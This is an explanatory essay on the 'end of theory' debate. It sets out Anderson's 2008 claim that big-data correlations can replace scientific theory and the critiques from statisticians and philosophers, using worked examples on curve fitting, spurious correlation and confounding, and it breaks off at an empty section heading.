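# Can statistical learning from data yield scientific knowledge? The "end of theory" debate

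## Background: fitting models to data and building theories

The "end of theory" debate is a dispute over whether science still needs theories once it has enough data. It takes its name from Chris Anderson's essay *The End of Theory* (2008). Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that algorithms searching very large data sets for correlations could replace the hypotheses, models and mechanisms scientists had relied on until then. (A mechanism is the set of parts and interactions that produce a phenomenon.) Statisticians, philosophers and scientists have argued about the claim since. Much of the argument now concerns machine learning, the family of methods that choose a flexible model from data mainly by how well it predicts. The debate rests on an older question about what a person knows if all they have is a model that fits the data.

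Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from statistics, and a spring with weights on it is enough to explain it.

### A spring and a straight line

MIT's *Curve-fitting, Train-validate-test*, a set of slides for a 2025 programming course, lists nineteen measurements of how far a spring hanging from a hook has stretched once the weight on its end stops bouncing. The masses range from 0.1 to 1 kilogram in steps of 50 grams.

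A model of the spring is a mathematical relation between mass and stretch. The simplest candidate is a straight line:

stretch = a × mass + b

The adjustable numbers a and b are the line's parameters, and fitting means choosing them so that the line runs as close as possible to the measurements. For each mass, the prediction error is the difference between the stretch the line predicts and the measured stretch. This error is a vertical distance on the graph because the line is meant to predict stretch from mass, as Eric Grimson explained in a 2016 MIT lecture on the same experiment. The usual method, least squares, squares the errors, adds them up and picks the a and b that make the sum smallest. Squaring stops errors above the line from cancelling errors below it. It also gives the sum a single lowest point, so there is exactly one best line.

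The result is a fitted model, a relation whose adjustable numbers come from data. The term covers both this two-parameter line and a neural network with billions of parameters. Fitting the network takes far more computing, but it also consists of adjusting numbers until an error is small.

For the thirteen masses up to 0.7 kg, the best line has a slope of 63.5 centimetres per kilogram and a b of 0.3 centimetres. Here it is beside some of the measurements, including three that had no part in the fit:

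| Mass (kg) | Measured stretch (cm) | Line fitted up to 0.7 kg (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 34.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.7 | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| 0.8 | 45.0 | 51.1 |
| 0.9 | 44.2 | 57.5 |
| 1.0 | 43.7 | 63.8 |

A small error on the data used for fitting is weak evidence that a model will predict new measurements well. A polynomial of degree n (a formula with powers of x up to xⁿ) can pass exactly through any n + 1 measurements taken at different values of x. A polynomial of degree 12 therefore fits all thirteen measurements at the lighter weights with no error. Extended one step further, to 0.75 kg, it predicts a stretch of 134 metres, while the spring actually stretched 45 centimetres.

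That is an extreme case of overfitting. The curve fits errors in the measurements, such as those from a misread ruler, as well as the underlying pattern. The standard precaution is to hold back some data and test the fitted model on them. In a follow-up lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer generated points from the formula y = 3x², added random noise, and fitted polynomials of degree 2, 4, 8 and 16. The degree-16 curve fitted these points best, accounting for more than 99 percent of the variation in y. He then generated a second set of points from the same formula with fresh noise and tested the original curves on it. The degree-16 curve now accounted for about 70 percent of the variation and the degree-2 curve for about 87 percent, nearly the same as before. Larger projects split the held-out data into two parts. MIT reserves "validation" data for choosing between kinds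 of model and "test" data for a final check on the chosen one, because a model selected for its performance on some data has an advantage on those data.

A model generalises if it predicts accurately on cases that were not used to fit it. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gives the usual formal definition of generalisation error, E[L(Y, φ(X))]. Here φ(X) is the prediction for a case X, Y is the true outcome, L measures how bad a miss is, and E is the average over infinitely many cases from the same distribution as the training data.

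The bottom rows of the table violate it. The line is off by less than 5 centimetres at every mass below 0.7 kg, but by 20 centimetres at 1 kg. Testing the line on a few held-out lighter masses would not have revealed the problem. Statisticians call such a difference between the conditions of fitting and the conditions of use a distribution shift. A physicist would have been more careful with the heavy weights, because a spring's stretch is proportional to the force on it (Hooke's law) only up to some maximum force. The slides suggest that this spring had reached its maximum, but we can't tell from the nineteen numbers alone, because something might have got in the spring's way.

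Adding the heavy weights to the fit does not correct the line either. Fitted to all nineteen measurements, the line accounts for 88 percent of the variation, which MIT calls "decent", but it implies that the spring hangs 6.6 centimetres below its resting position with no weight on it. A physicist would want the experiment to give the spring's stiffness, and the estimate is 15.5 newtons per metre from the lighter masses and 21.5 from all nineteen measurements.

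### Correlation

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. For pairs of measurements (xᵢ, yᵢ) with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The correlation coefficient ranges from −1 (all points on a falling line) to +1 (all points on a rising line). For the nineteen spring measurements, it is about 0.94. A value of zero rules out only a straight-line trend. For example, points on the curve y = 3x², taken evenly on both sides of x = 0, have a correlation of zero even though x completely determines y.

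Swapping x and y leaves the correlation formula unchanged, so mass correlates with stretch exactly as strongly as stretch correlates with mass. Causation, however, has a direction, since adding mass stretches the spring but stretching the spring by hand adds no mass.

Anderson and his critics often use "correlation" to mean any statistical dependence, which is also symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* notes that if smoking raises the probability of lung cancer, then lung cancer raises the probability that the patient smokes.

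### What scientists expect of a theory

A theory, as the term is used here, is a set of statements about what exists in a domain and how it behaves, from which one can derive many observations. A theory can take some of its numbers from data. The computer scientist Peter Norvig (2011), in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, points out that Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², is a trained model, because physicists obtain the constant G by statistical inference from experiments. If theories differ from mere fits, the difference must be in what people can do with them.

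Prediction is the least controversial use of a theory, and fitted models can also predict. Scientists expect a theory to explain as well. Hooke's law explains little, since it gives the amount a metal stretches but not the reason, which lies in how the metal's atoms pull back when a force displaces them. In practice, too, a model that serves one aim may not serve the other. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, complains that researchers in many disciplines build statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation, and then assume that a model that explains well must also predict well.

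Other questions are about what would happen if somebody intervened to change something. If you cut the spring in half and hang the same weight from one of the pieces, that piece will stretch half as far as the whole spring did. The table contains no cut springs, and refitting the line would not produce that answer, but it follows from the idea that every coil contributes its own share of the stretch. The philosopher James Woodward used such interventions to define causation. *The Statistical Nature of Causation* sets out his definition, in which X is a cause of Y if and only if an intervention that changed X would change the probability of Y. The intervention must change X in a way that is statistically unconnected with any other cause of Y.

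Finally, a theory should carry over to new cases. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a half-kilogram mass would stretch the spring by about 5 centimetres. The fitted line still gives 32, because its slope depends on the Earth's gravity. Hooke's law relates stretch to force, so it gives the right answer once the force is calculated with lunar gravity. Norvig gives a simpler example, in which each justice of the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other when they meet. For n justices, the formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the same number of handshakes as a table covering every n from 0 to 9. Norvig calls the formula and the table the same theory, using the word more loosely than above. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 handshakes, but the table would have no entry.

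### Hypothesis, model, test

Textbooks describe a cycle by which scientists arrive at theories of this kind, and Anderson declared that cycle obsolete. In his summary, which is fair enough, scientists form a testable hypothesis about how some part of the world works, turn it into a model, and run experiments that confirm or falsify the model. They learn not to draw conclusions just because two quantities are correlated, since the correlation could be coincidence, and to look for the mechanism that connects them.

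In the spring example, the hypothesis that stretch is proportional to force comes before the data and determines which data are worth collecting. Written as a model, it implies that twice the weight gives twice the stretch and that no weight gives none. The experimenter checks this by hanging weights that nobody has tried yet. The results agree with the model up to 0.7 kg, apart from some scatter, but not above that. The hypothesis therefore needs a limit, which the experimenter tests next.

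Real research is less orderly. People were impatient with the guessing half of the cycle long before computers existed. In a passage that MIT reproduces, Robert Hooke complained that natural science had been "too long made only a work of the Brain and the Fancy" and called for a return to plain observation.

### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians were already having a dispute similar to the one Anderson started in print in August 2001, seven years before his essay. Breiman had joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980 after thirteen years as a consultant. When he began reading the journals, he was bemused that every article opened by assuming that a particular model had generated the data. His 2001 paper, subtitled *The Two Cultures*, divides statisticians by whether they make that assumption.

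Breiman pictures nature as a black box. Input variables x go in, a response y comes out, and the statistician wants to predict y or to learn how nature connects the two. In the data modelling culture, the statistician assumes a form for the inside of the box, with a few unknown parameters and some random noise, and uses the data to estimate the parameters. Hooke's law plus measurement error is a data model of the spring. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the modeller treats the inside of the box as complex and unknown, looks for any function that predicts y from x, perhaps a neural network or a decision tree (a branching series of yes-no questions), and judges it by its accuracy on a test set. Both cultures produce fitted models, but they differ over whether the formula is supposed to resemble the process that produced the data.

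Breiman guessed that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2 percent to the second. Bradley Efron, in a comment published with the paper, thought the second was much larger, at least around Stanford. The second culture was already the norm in computer science. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls that computer scientists in the 1990s concentrated on algorithms and prediction and largely ignored traditional statistics, often with success.

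Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model, and hold for nature only if the model resembles it. The usual checks for resemblance are weak. He once simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Several models can also pass such tests equally well while describing nature differently. He thought predictive accuracy was a more trustworthy test.

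His evidence came partly from consulting. He had tried to detect chlorine in chemical compounds for the US Environmental Protection Agency, using their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into. He fitted a decision tree on 25,000 compounds and tested it on 5,000 others, where it was right 95 percent of the time. The procedure still relied on theory, because the tree chose among 1,500 yes-no questions designed with the help of chemists' knowledge of the marks chlorine leaves in a spectrum. An earlier attempt to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels from more than 450 weather variables had failed because it produced too many false alarms.

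Breiman also reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression, a standard data model, wrongly predicted whether a patient would survive in 17.4 percent of cases, hardly better than the 20.6 percent error from predicting that everyone would survive. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced the error to 12.3 percent and identified different variables as important. Breiman concluded from cases like this that the more accurate model also gives more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. Three small medical and genetic data sets are weak evidence for that conclusion, but it shows that he still wanted to learn about mechanisms and saw prediction as the better way to do so.

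In his reply, the British statistician David Cox accepted that a purely empirical black box is sometimes best when new cases resemble the old ones, as in short-term flood forecasting. But new cases often differ from the old ones. Cox asked, for example, what would happen to the yearly number of cancers in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10 percent. The available data address such a question only indirectly, and he argued that predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted the passage in his rejoinder and wrote, "I agree." He objected to statisticians using only data models, and he allowed that the best solution to a problem might be a data model, an algorithmic one or a combination. He also wrote that every project he had worked on began with an objective, never with a heap of data and the hope of finding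 some use for it.

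## What Anderson claimed in 2008

*Wired* put Anderson's essay online on 23 June 2008 and ran it as the cover story of its July issue. The essay fills about two printed pages and gives more space to examples than to argument. Anderson was familiar with the scientific community he was provoking. The profile *Chris Anderson* on the website Edge, which hosted a debate about the essay, lists a physics degree, a research job at Los Alamos National Laboratory and editorial posts at *Nature* and *Science*.

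Anderson thought the amount of data had changed. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and one terabyte would hold the text of every word a person hears in a lifetime. In WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*, a radio interview about the essay, he said Google was processing about a petabyte every 72 minutes. He thought data on this scale called for a different method, and that Google had already found it.

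### Four premises and a conclusion

Anderson does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. All models are wrong. (The line comes from the statistician George Box, who added that some are useful.)
2. Scientists needed models anyway, because they had too little data to manage without them.
3. With petabytes of data, statistical algorithms can find patterns without any hypothesis about what the data might show.
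4. Such patterns are enough, as Google's success in search, translation and advertising proves.
5. Therefore science can advance without models, theories or mechanisms.

Premise 2 is mostly implicit. Anderson asks what choice scientists had but to use models, and then says that companies with abundant data no longer have to settle for wrong models. This makes sense only if scientists used models because they lacked data.

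The conclusion combines four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

| What science can drop | Anderson's wording | Support in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | "We can analyze the data without hypotheses about what it might show" | Premise 3 |
| Models | "We can stop looking for models" | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Causes | "Correlation supersedes causation" | Premise 4 |
| Explanations | Science can advance without "really any mechanistic explanation at all" | None directly |

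If premise 3 is true, it supports most of Anderson's claim about hypotheses. An analyst could start work without a hypothesis, but might still need one later to test whether a pattern is real.

The claim about models is harder to defend. An algorithm that finds a pattern in data produces a fitted model, and if all models are wrong, that one is too. Box's maxim therefore gives no reason to prefer the algorithm's model to a scientist's, and at most it removes one reason to prefer the scientist's.

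Premise 4 supports the claim about causes only to the extent that Google's tasks resemble those of science. Anderson also writes that the more biologists learn, the further they find themselves from a model that can explain biology. That is a reason to think explanations are hard to find, but science may still need them badly.

### From advertising to science

Anderson's simplest example is Google's ranking of web pages. He told WNYC Studios that older search engines tried to work out what a page was about, while Google looked at which sites linked to it and gave more weight to links from highly ranked sites. Nobody at Google had to know why people made those links. But the method depends on people linking mostly to pages they find worth reading, and site owners who buy links to climb the ranking undermine it.

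Translation is a better case for Anderson. In *The Google Way of Science*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes how Google trained its French–English system on Canadian documents that exist in both languages. The program matched passages across the two versions and used no French grammar. Norvig, Google's head of research, once boasted to Kelly that nobody who worked on the Chinese translator spoke Chinese. Kelly thought the results fell short of expert level but were good enough to give the gist. Translation of that quality didn't require linguistic theory, though it still depended on the knowledge of the people who had translated the documents. Anderson says that Google could translate Klingon into Farsi as easily as French into German, "given equal corpus data", but that condition would be hard to meet for Klingon and Farsi.

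In advertising, Google matched ads to web pages without any knowledge of either, and Anderson concludes that "Google was right". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff disputed the word "right". In his reply, which *Edge 248* (2008) reproduces in full, he says that Google has only been effective for the moment. The difference between being right and being effective matters when the argument is extended from advertising to science. An advertiser wants to know which ad people will click on this week. A bad guess costs little and shows up quickly, and the company can refit the model when tastes change. Errors on most scientific questions are more serious, or harder to detect and correct.

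Rushkoff had watched market research firms work this way for both sides in the 2004 US presidential election. They looked for households likely to contain swing voters, using facts such as whether the family had a cat or a dog and whether its car had two doors or four. Such a correlation may be all a canvasser needs to decide whom to phone, but a campaign that wants to change those voters' minds has to know something about their reasons. Anderson had remarked that what matters is what people do, not why they do it. In *The end of theory in science?*, the philosopher Pigliucci (2009) replied that this depends on the case.

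Anderson also makes the step look easier than it is, because coincidence is the only danger he mentions in relying on correlations. *The End of Theory? Not Likely* (2008), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that petabytes of data would remove that danger but describes another. Suppose that people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, and that the sample is too large for this to be chance. Spinach may build muscle, or people in poor health, who tend to have weak muscles, may dislike spinach, perhaps because it is bad for them. If it is bad for them, a campaign to make everyone eat more of it would do harm. A larger sample makes the correlation more certain but doesn't show which explanation is true.

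The statistician Andrew Gelman was friendlier to Anderson than most. In comments that *Edge 248* also reprints, he said Anderson had a point, because a statistical model fills in the spaces between data, and denser data leave less to fill in. Someone who had measured the spring at every gram up to a kilogram could look up the stretch for any weight in that range and would hardly need a fitted line. But Gelman added that many analyses end in a simple comparison, such as whether treatment A works better than treatment B. An analyst making such a comparison still has to worry about whether the two groups were alike to begin with and whether the result will hold for other people, however large the sample is.

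### Physics starved of data

Anderson begins his discussion of science with physics. He says that Newton's mechanics was a crude approximation and that quantum mechanics is no doubt a caricature of some deeper reality too. Physicists have since drifted, he says, into speculation about grand unified theories, because the experiments that could falsify them need energies that are too high and accelerators that are too expensive. He calls this the "beautiful story" phase of a discipline "starved of data".

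The passage is odd in an essay about having too much data, because it describes theorists who lack the measurements they need. The Princeton post reasonably concludes that more data would make their theories more useful. Physics in general was not short of data, though. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to start up, and the physicist Sean Carroll, in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), cites an estimate that it would produce 10 petabytes a second and store 15 petabytes a year. A year's archive would therefore equal a second and a half of output. Physicists discard the rest within moments, so they have to decide beforehand which kinds of collisions are worth keeping.

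Carroll's main objection is about what the patterns are for. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler searched through Tycho Brahe's records of the planets and found three regularities. One of them is that a planet's period T grows with the size of its orbit a (half the ellipse's longer axis) as

T ∝ a^(3/2)

Later in the century, Newton derived all three of Kepler's laws from his own laws of motion and gravitation. Carroll says this gave astronomers rules with a far wider range, and that they could now claim to understand what was going on. He considers such understanding the primary goal of science and calls hypotheses "the whole point".

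Kepler's example also partly supports Anderson. Kepler found his laws in a data set that was large for its time, decades before Newton's theory explained them. Carroll calls the laws a major advance, but he objects to stopping there. Although he admits that a simple model may be hard or impossible to find for some messy phenomena, he thinks scientists should still look for one.

### Venter's microbes

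Anderson's "best practical example" is the work of J. Craig Venter, an American geneticist who had helped to speed up shotgun sequencing. In this method a machine reads DNA in short fragments and a computer joins them where they overlap. From 2003 Venter sailed around the world collecting seawater, and sequenced the DNA of all the microbes in a sample at once. Anderson credits him with discovering thousands of new species while knowing almost nothing about them, including what they looked like or how they lived. He had only a "statistical blip", a sequence that matched nothing in the database and so "must represent a new species".

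That "must" relies on a good deal of biology. A computer can report that a string of letters has no close match. To infer a new species from it, a biologist has to assume that the string came from an organism and is not a reading error, and that organisms of the same species have similar DNA because they inherited it from common ancestors. The biologist also needs a rule for how different two sequences have to be to count as separate species. For bacteria that rule is partly a convention, since they don't interbreed as animals do and can pass genes to unrelated neighbours.

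Venter described his results more carefully than Anderson did. In a remark that Edge quoted in its introduction to Anderson's essay, Venter mainly counted genes. He said the first third of the voyage had yielded about 6 million new ones, doubling the number in the public databases. He qualified the term "species", referring to "unique biological entities if you call those species".

Anderson allows that Venter could make some guesses about his microbes, such as that they live on sunlight, if their sequences resembled those of better-known species. These guesses use still more biology, because someone first had to find out what the genes do in the better-known species, and inferring a similar way of life from similar genes relies on the theory of evolution. The variety in the samples was also interesting partly because, according to ecological theory, a few species should crowd out the rest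 when many compete for the same light and nutrients, yet the seawater contained many species.

A sequence also leaves most of a biologist's questions unanswered, as Venter knew. In Noema's *How Seawater’s Teeming Life May Change Our Own*, he recalls the "minimal cell" his team announced in 2016, a bacterium with a synthetic genome cut down to the genes it needs to survive. The team had the complete sequence because they had built it, but they still did not know what up to a quarter of the genes did.

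The voyage does support the claim about hypotheses, since Venter found a great many microbes without predicting which ones he would find. Biologists had already argued about this kind of research during the Human Genome Project. According to *Defining the Scientific method* (2009), an editorial in the journal *Nature Methods*, many of them saw the project as a serious break with the rule that proper research starts from a hypothesis. It went ahead because others persuaded them that the information would be vital anyway.

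The editorial agrees with Anderson that biology is very complex but draws the opposite conclusion, that this complexity will probably make it impossible to understand biology fully from correlations alone. It says the method works for Google because language has simple rules and low complexity. Linguists are still trying to write down those rules, which weakens the contrast with biology. The editorial's practical proposal is more convincing. Biologists can use large surveys to identify genes and proteins, then use ordinary experiments to find out what they do.

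### The line Norvig never said

To support his claim that models are dispensable, Anderson wrote that Norvig, speaking at a technology conference in March 2008, had updated Box's maxim to "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them."

Norvig gives a different account in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*. Before the essay came out, a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether he had said at the conference that all models are wrong "and you don't need them anyway". He replied that he had quoted Box's line, including the part about some models being useful. As far as he could remember, his point was that if the model is going to be wrong anyway, one might as well see whether a computer can quickly learn one from data, and save a person the work of deriving it. *Wired* then printed a line that matched neither the question nor his answer, and Norvig writes of it, "That's a silly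 statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it."

Norvig also reports that he met Anderson at Google later that summer and asked him about the article, and that Anderson answered, "I was going for a reaction." Only Norvig reports this exchange, but it fits what Anderson said on the radio. When WNYC Studios asked him to confirm that he thought the old scientific method was becoming obsolete, Anderson admitted that magazine editors sometimes overstate things for effect and asked to "delete the word 'obsolete.'" He now described data-led science as an additional tool, like a microscope or a telescope. He said that correlation was enough for the time being and that "Theory some day will follow." He also suggested that petabytes of data might have helped earlier scientists reach their theories more quickly.

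Anderson did not retreat completely. In the same interview he said that data alone could answer an entirely new class of scientific questions, and that the world was too complex for people to understand in full detail. But when the interviewer asked whether the "Google model" knew what the universe is made of, he said that it didn't and maybe couldn't, and that it might allow people "to act in the absence of knowledge". This is a much weaker claim than the one in the essay. In 2013 the essay's page at *Wired* still included the Norvig line, and the only correction there concerned the software on a research computer.

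Norvig's own claim is weaker than the one Anderson attributed to him. He thinks that in some messy domains, particularly those involving people, no general theory will fit into an equation as short as F = ma. If the data in such a domain are dense enough, it may be better not to assume in advance that the relation has a particular shape, such as a straight line. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, predicts a new case by averaging the outcomes of the most similar cases on record. Norvig calls this a model too. He expects science to have more models as data accumulate, many of them too complex for anyone to grasp fully, and he thinks Anderson's article should have focused on this difficulty.

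The two positions differ sharply on spelling correction. Kelly says that Google's corrector has no theory of spelling and consists entirely of records of what people meant when they typed a given string. Norvig, who had used spelling correction as an example in his talk, says that you can build a corrector from data without the labour of linguists, "but you need a model". The usual model assumes that word frequencies stay stable over time, that a word's probability depends on the words just before it, and that people make small slips more often than large ones. These assumptions are crude, and Norvig says they leave out a lot, but they are good enough for the task.

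Fernando Pereira, a computer scientist who worked on such methods, made the same point about biology. In a passage that a reader quoted under Carroll's post, he asked where Anderson thought the statistical algorithms came from. The biological methods Anderson admired all depend on statistical models of the genome and of how species are related. Without constraints from scientific theories, Pereira wrote, "all that number crunching will just memorize the experimental data", as the degree-12 polynomial did with the spring.

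### A modest and a strong version

Anderson's essay and his later remarks suggest two theses, which it helps to keep apart.

The modest version of Anderson's claim is that algorithms can find reliable patterns in large data sets without a specific hypothesis, and that scientists can often use those patterns before anyone can explain them. The strong version is that, given enough data, such patterns can replace hypotheses, models, causes and explanations throughout science.

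Hardly anyone in the first round of replies rejected the modest version. Norvig accepted it, and so in effect did Anderson on the radio. Kelly named it "Correlative Analytics" and predicted that it would join the existing methods without replacing any of them. He also suspected that systems like Google's contain implicit models that nobody can read, so that only "theories we understand" are ending. He cited the historian George Dyson, who says that people expect a model to work and expect to understand it, and that systems like Google's meet only the first expectation.

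Not everyone agreed that the modest version was new. W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine supercomputer, said in the *Edge 248* discussion that scientists have always begun by looking for simple patterns in what they observe. They extrapolate from those patterns, and when the extrapolation fails, they make new models and test them. In his view, petabytes of data give scientists more to look through but don't change this procedure.

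Anderson's essay literally states the strong version, which persisted despite his own doubts. In *In the realm of Big Data*, Bryant and Raja (2014) acknowledge that he may have meant it more as a provocation than as a formal claim, but find that the issue had gained momentum since. In 2018 the science journalist John Timmer, in *First the cloud, now AI takes on the scientific method*, responded to a new column that said Anderson had been right about theory but had named cloud computing as the cause when it was really AI.

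*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) describes a "theory-free ideal" that has spread through data-driven research. "Theory" here means any prior commitment or conjecture about the thing under study, which is broader than its usual meaning. According to the paper, researchers rarely argue for the ideal, and it appears mostly in how they describe their methods and results.

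## Whether correlation is enough

Anderson wrote that with petabytes of data, correlation is enough. A correlation can be a coincidence that won't recur, or it can recur reliably and still be a poor guide to what would happen if somebody acted on it. The Princeton post granted Anderson that petabytes get rid of coincidences, but that depends on whether the data set grew by covering more cases or by recording more about each case.

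### Coincidence

A table with 1,000 columns of unrelated random numbers contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of columns. Suppose an analyst tests the correlation of every pair at the 1 percent significance level, which means two unrelated columns pass only 1 percent of the time. About 5,000 pairs will pass by chance.

That number is the same whether the table has a hundred rows or a million. Extra rows do make the lucky correlations weaker, though, while extra columns make the strongest of them stronger:

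| Columns | Rows | Strongest correlation to expect by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | about 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 0.07 |

With 1,000 columns and 100 rows, a real correlation of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from the many chance correlations of similar strength. With 10,000 rows, it is six times as strong as the strongest correlation likely to arise by chance. Adding rows therefore reduces the problem, while adding columns slowly worsens it. For p columns and n rows, the strongest chance correlation is roughly proportional to √(ln p / n). A study that measures 20,000 genes in 100 patients has a great deal of data, but mostly because it has many variables, which make chance correlations stronger.

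Statisticians have two standard remedies. The first is to make the test stricter by dividing the 1 percent by the number of pairs, which limits the chance of even one lucky pass in the whole table to at most 1 percent. A correlation must then be a little over 0.5 to pass with 100 rows, but only 0.06 with 10,000. The second is to check the surviving pairs on new data. Of the 5,000 lucky pairs, about 50 would pass the original 1 percent test again on a new table, and only about 25 of those would correlate in the same direction as before. A third table would probably eliminate the rest.

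Both remedies assume that the rows are independent, but figures that change gradually over time are not. Hosni and Vulpiani (2018), in *Data Science and the Art of Modelling*, cite a correlation of 99.26 percent between the divorce rate in Maine and American margarine consumption from 2000 to 2009. Both fell over the decade, and any two quantities that fall steadily will correlate strongly. Ten such yearly figures provide far less information than ten independent observations, so a search through thousands of series will find many matches like this one.

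### What Ramsey theory guarantees

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than significance tests. They claim to prove that any sufficiently large database must contain correlations that arise only from its size, and that most correlations are of this kind.

Their argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before some regularity in it becomes unavoidable. Its best-known example is that any party of six people includes either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other. One guest, Anna, must either know at least three of the other five or not know at least three of them. If she knows three, and any two of those know each other, then those two and Anna all know each other. If no two of the three know each other, they are three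 strangers. The same reasoning works if there are three she doesn't know.

Ramsey's theorem generalises this. For any whole numbers b, n and c, there is a size γ such that, however the n-element groups of a set with more than γ elements are sorted into c classes, the set contains b elements whose n-element groups all belong to the same class. At the party, b is 3, n is 2 (pairs of guests), c is 2 (acquainted or not) and γ is 5. Van der Waerden's related theorem concerns sequences. The string 01100110 has no three equal digits at equal intervals, but adding either a 0 or a 1 at the end produces three, and every string of nine binary digits contains three. An analyst who saw the same event recur at equal intervals might take it for a law.

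These theorems also hold for random data, and Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They count a string as random if no program shorter than the string can generate it. Nearly all long strings are random in this sense, because the fraction of strings of length n that a program can shorten by αn digits is below 2^(−αn). Since all long strings contain Ramsey's patterns, Calude and Longo conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

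The theorems are sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. "Nearly all strings" gives every possible string equal weight, as if people filled databases by tossing coins. In one of their own illustrations, Calude and Longo report that good compression software shortens files by 13.6 percent on average, and calculate that the chance of shortening a random string of 2,048 digits by that much is below 10⁻⁸². Ordinary files compress so much more than random strings because they contain real regularities.

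The definition of "spurious" is also too broad. An hourly record of daylight contains equal digits at equal intervals, and so does any long enough random string. The daylight pattern is therefore spurious under the definition, even though it will continue tomorrow. The theorems also guarantee only patterns that are very small compared with the data. Mathematicians have conjectured that any string of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) digits must contain ten equal digits at equal intervals, while a petabyte holds about 10¹⁶ digits. The length they have proved sufficient is vastly larger than 2¹⁰⁰.

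The theorems also don't affect the practice of testing patterns on new data. If an analyst splits a large database in half, Ramsey's theorem guarantees some pattern in each half, but it doesn't guarantee that the same variables will show the same pattern in both. Calude and Longo allow in a footnote that scientists can use big data to test hypotheses, and they accept that people can predict from a correlation for as long as it lasts. Their argument does count against trusting a pattern simply because a computer found it in a large database. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, read it as a proof that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as data grow, but it includes no count of the true correlations.

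*Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Pawliuk and Waddell, 2019) puts the mathematics to better use by counting the unavoidable patterns and looking only at the excess. Goodman's 1959 theorem gives the minimum number of uniform trios, which, like those at the party, are all similar or all dissimilar. In large sets this minimum approaches a quarter of all trios. Pawliuk and Waddell applied the theorem to the records of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 votes, treating two members as similar if they had differed on no more than a chosen number of votes. About 3.4 million of the 13.6 million possible trios had to be uniform, however the members had voted. But exceeding the minimum proves little by itself, because chance can produce an excess. If 80 percent of pairs are similar and their arrangement is random, 52 percent of trios will be uniform. The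 informative comparison is with what chance would produce. Pawliuk and Waddell also make this comparison, as does an ordinary significance test.

### One table, two stories

Coincidence is thus a manageable problem, and Anderson was right that data can help with it. But a real correlation, like the one between spinach and strong muscles, can still have several explanations. Calude and Longo cite a survey of 56,000 students at the University of Illinois in which students who drank more had lower grades. According to the text they quote, alcohol may make people stupid, weak students may drink more to begin with, hangovers may keep people away from class, or students in trouble may drink to forget it.

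Invented figures for 1,000 students show why more data would not settle the matter:

| | Heavy drinkers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 500 | 500 |
| Often miss lectures | 400 | 100 |
| Fail the year | 170 | 80 |

Among both heavy drinkers and other students, 40 percent of those who often miss lectures fail, compared with 10 percent of those who attend. Overall, heavy drinkers are about twice as likely to fail as other students, 34 percent against 16. Suppose the college stops all heavy drinking. How many students will fail the following year?

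Some students may have lost interest in their subject, so they skip lectures and drink because they have free time. Missing lectures would then lead to both drinking and failing, making it a confounder, a factor that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. The ban would not change the number who fail, which would stay at 250. Alternatively, students may miss lectures because they have hangovers. The ban would then raise everyone's attendance to that of the students who never drank heavily, and 160 would fail. The table fits both explanations equally well, and the same kind of data on another million students would not show which is right.

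The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(fail | sober) is the probability that a student who happens to be sober fails, and P(fail | do(sober)) is the probability that a student fails if somebody makes them sober. If missing lectures is a confounder, then

P(fail | sober) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16

P(fail | do(sober)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

The first line uses the share of sober students who miss lectures (20 percent). The second uses the share of all students who do (50 percent), because sobering students up doesn't change how many are bored. If hangovers cause the absences instead, sobering students up does change how many miss lectures, and both probabilities are 0.16.

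Analysts often deal with confounders by comparing like with like, in this case drinkers and non-drinkers with the same attendance. The comparison shows no difference, which is the right answer if boredom is the cause. If hangovers are the cause, the comparison hides the harm of drinking, because drinking does its harm by reducing attendance, which the comparison holds fixed. The analyst has to know something about students that isn't in the table to choose the right comparison.

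An experiment could show whether drinking causes students to fail. If the college tossed a coin for each heavy drinker and persuaded those who got heads to stop, the two groups would be about equally bored at the start, and any large difference in failures afterwards would be due to the drinking. The result would still be a correlation, between the coin toss and failing, but it would be enough because the college chose at random whom to persuade, not because it had more data.

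### The skilled driver

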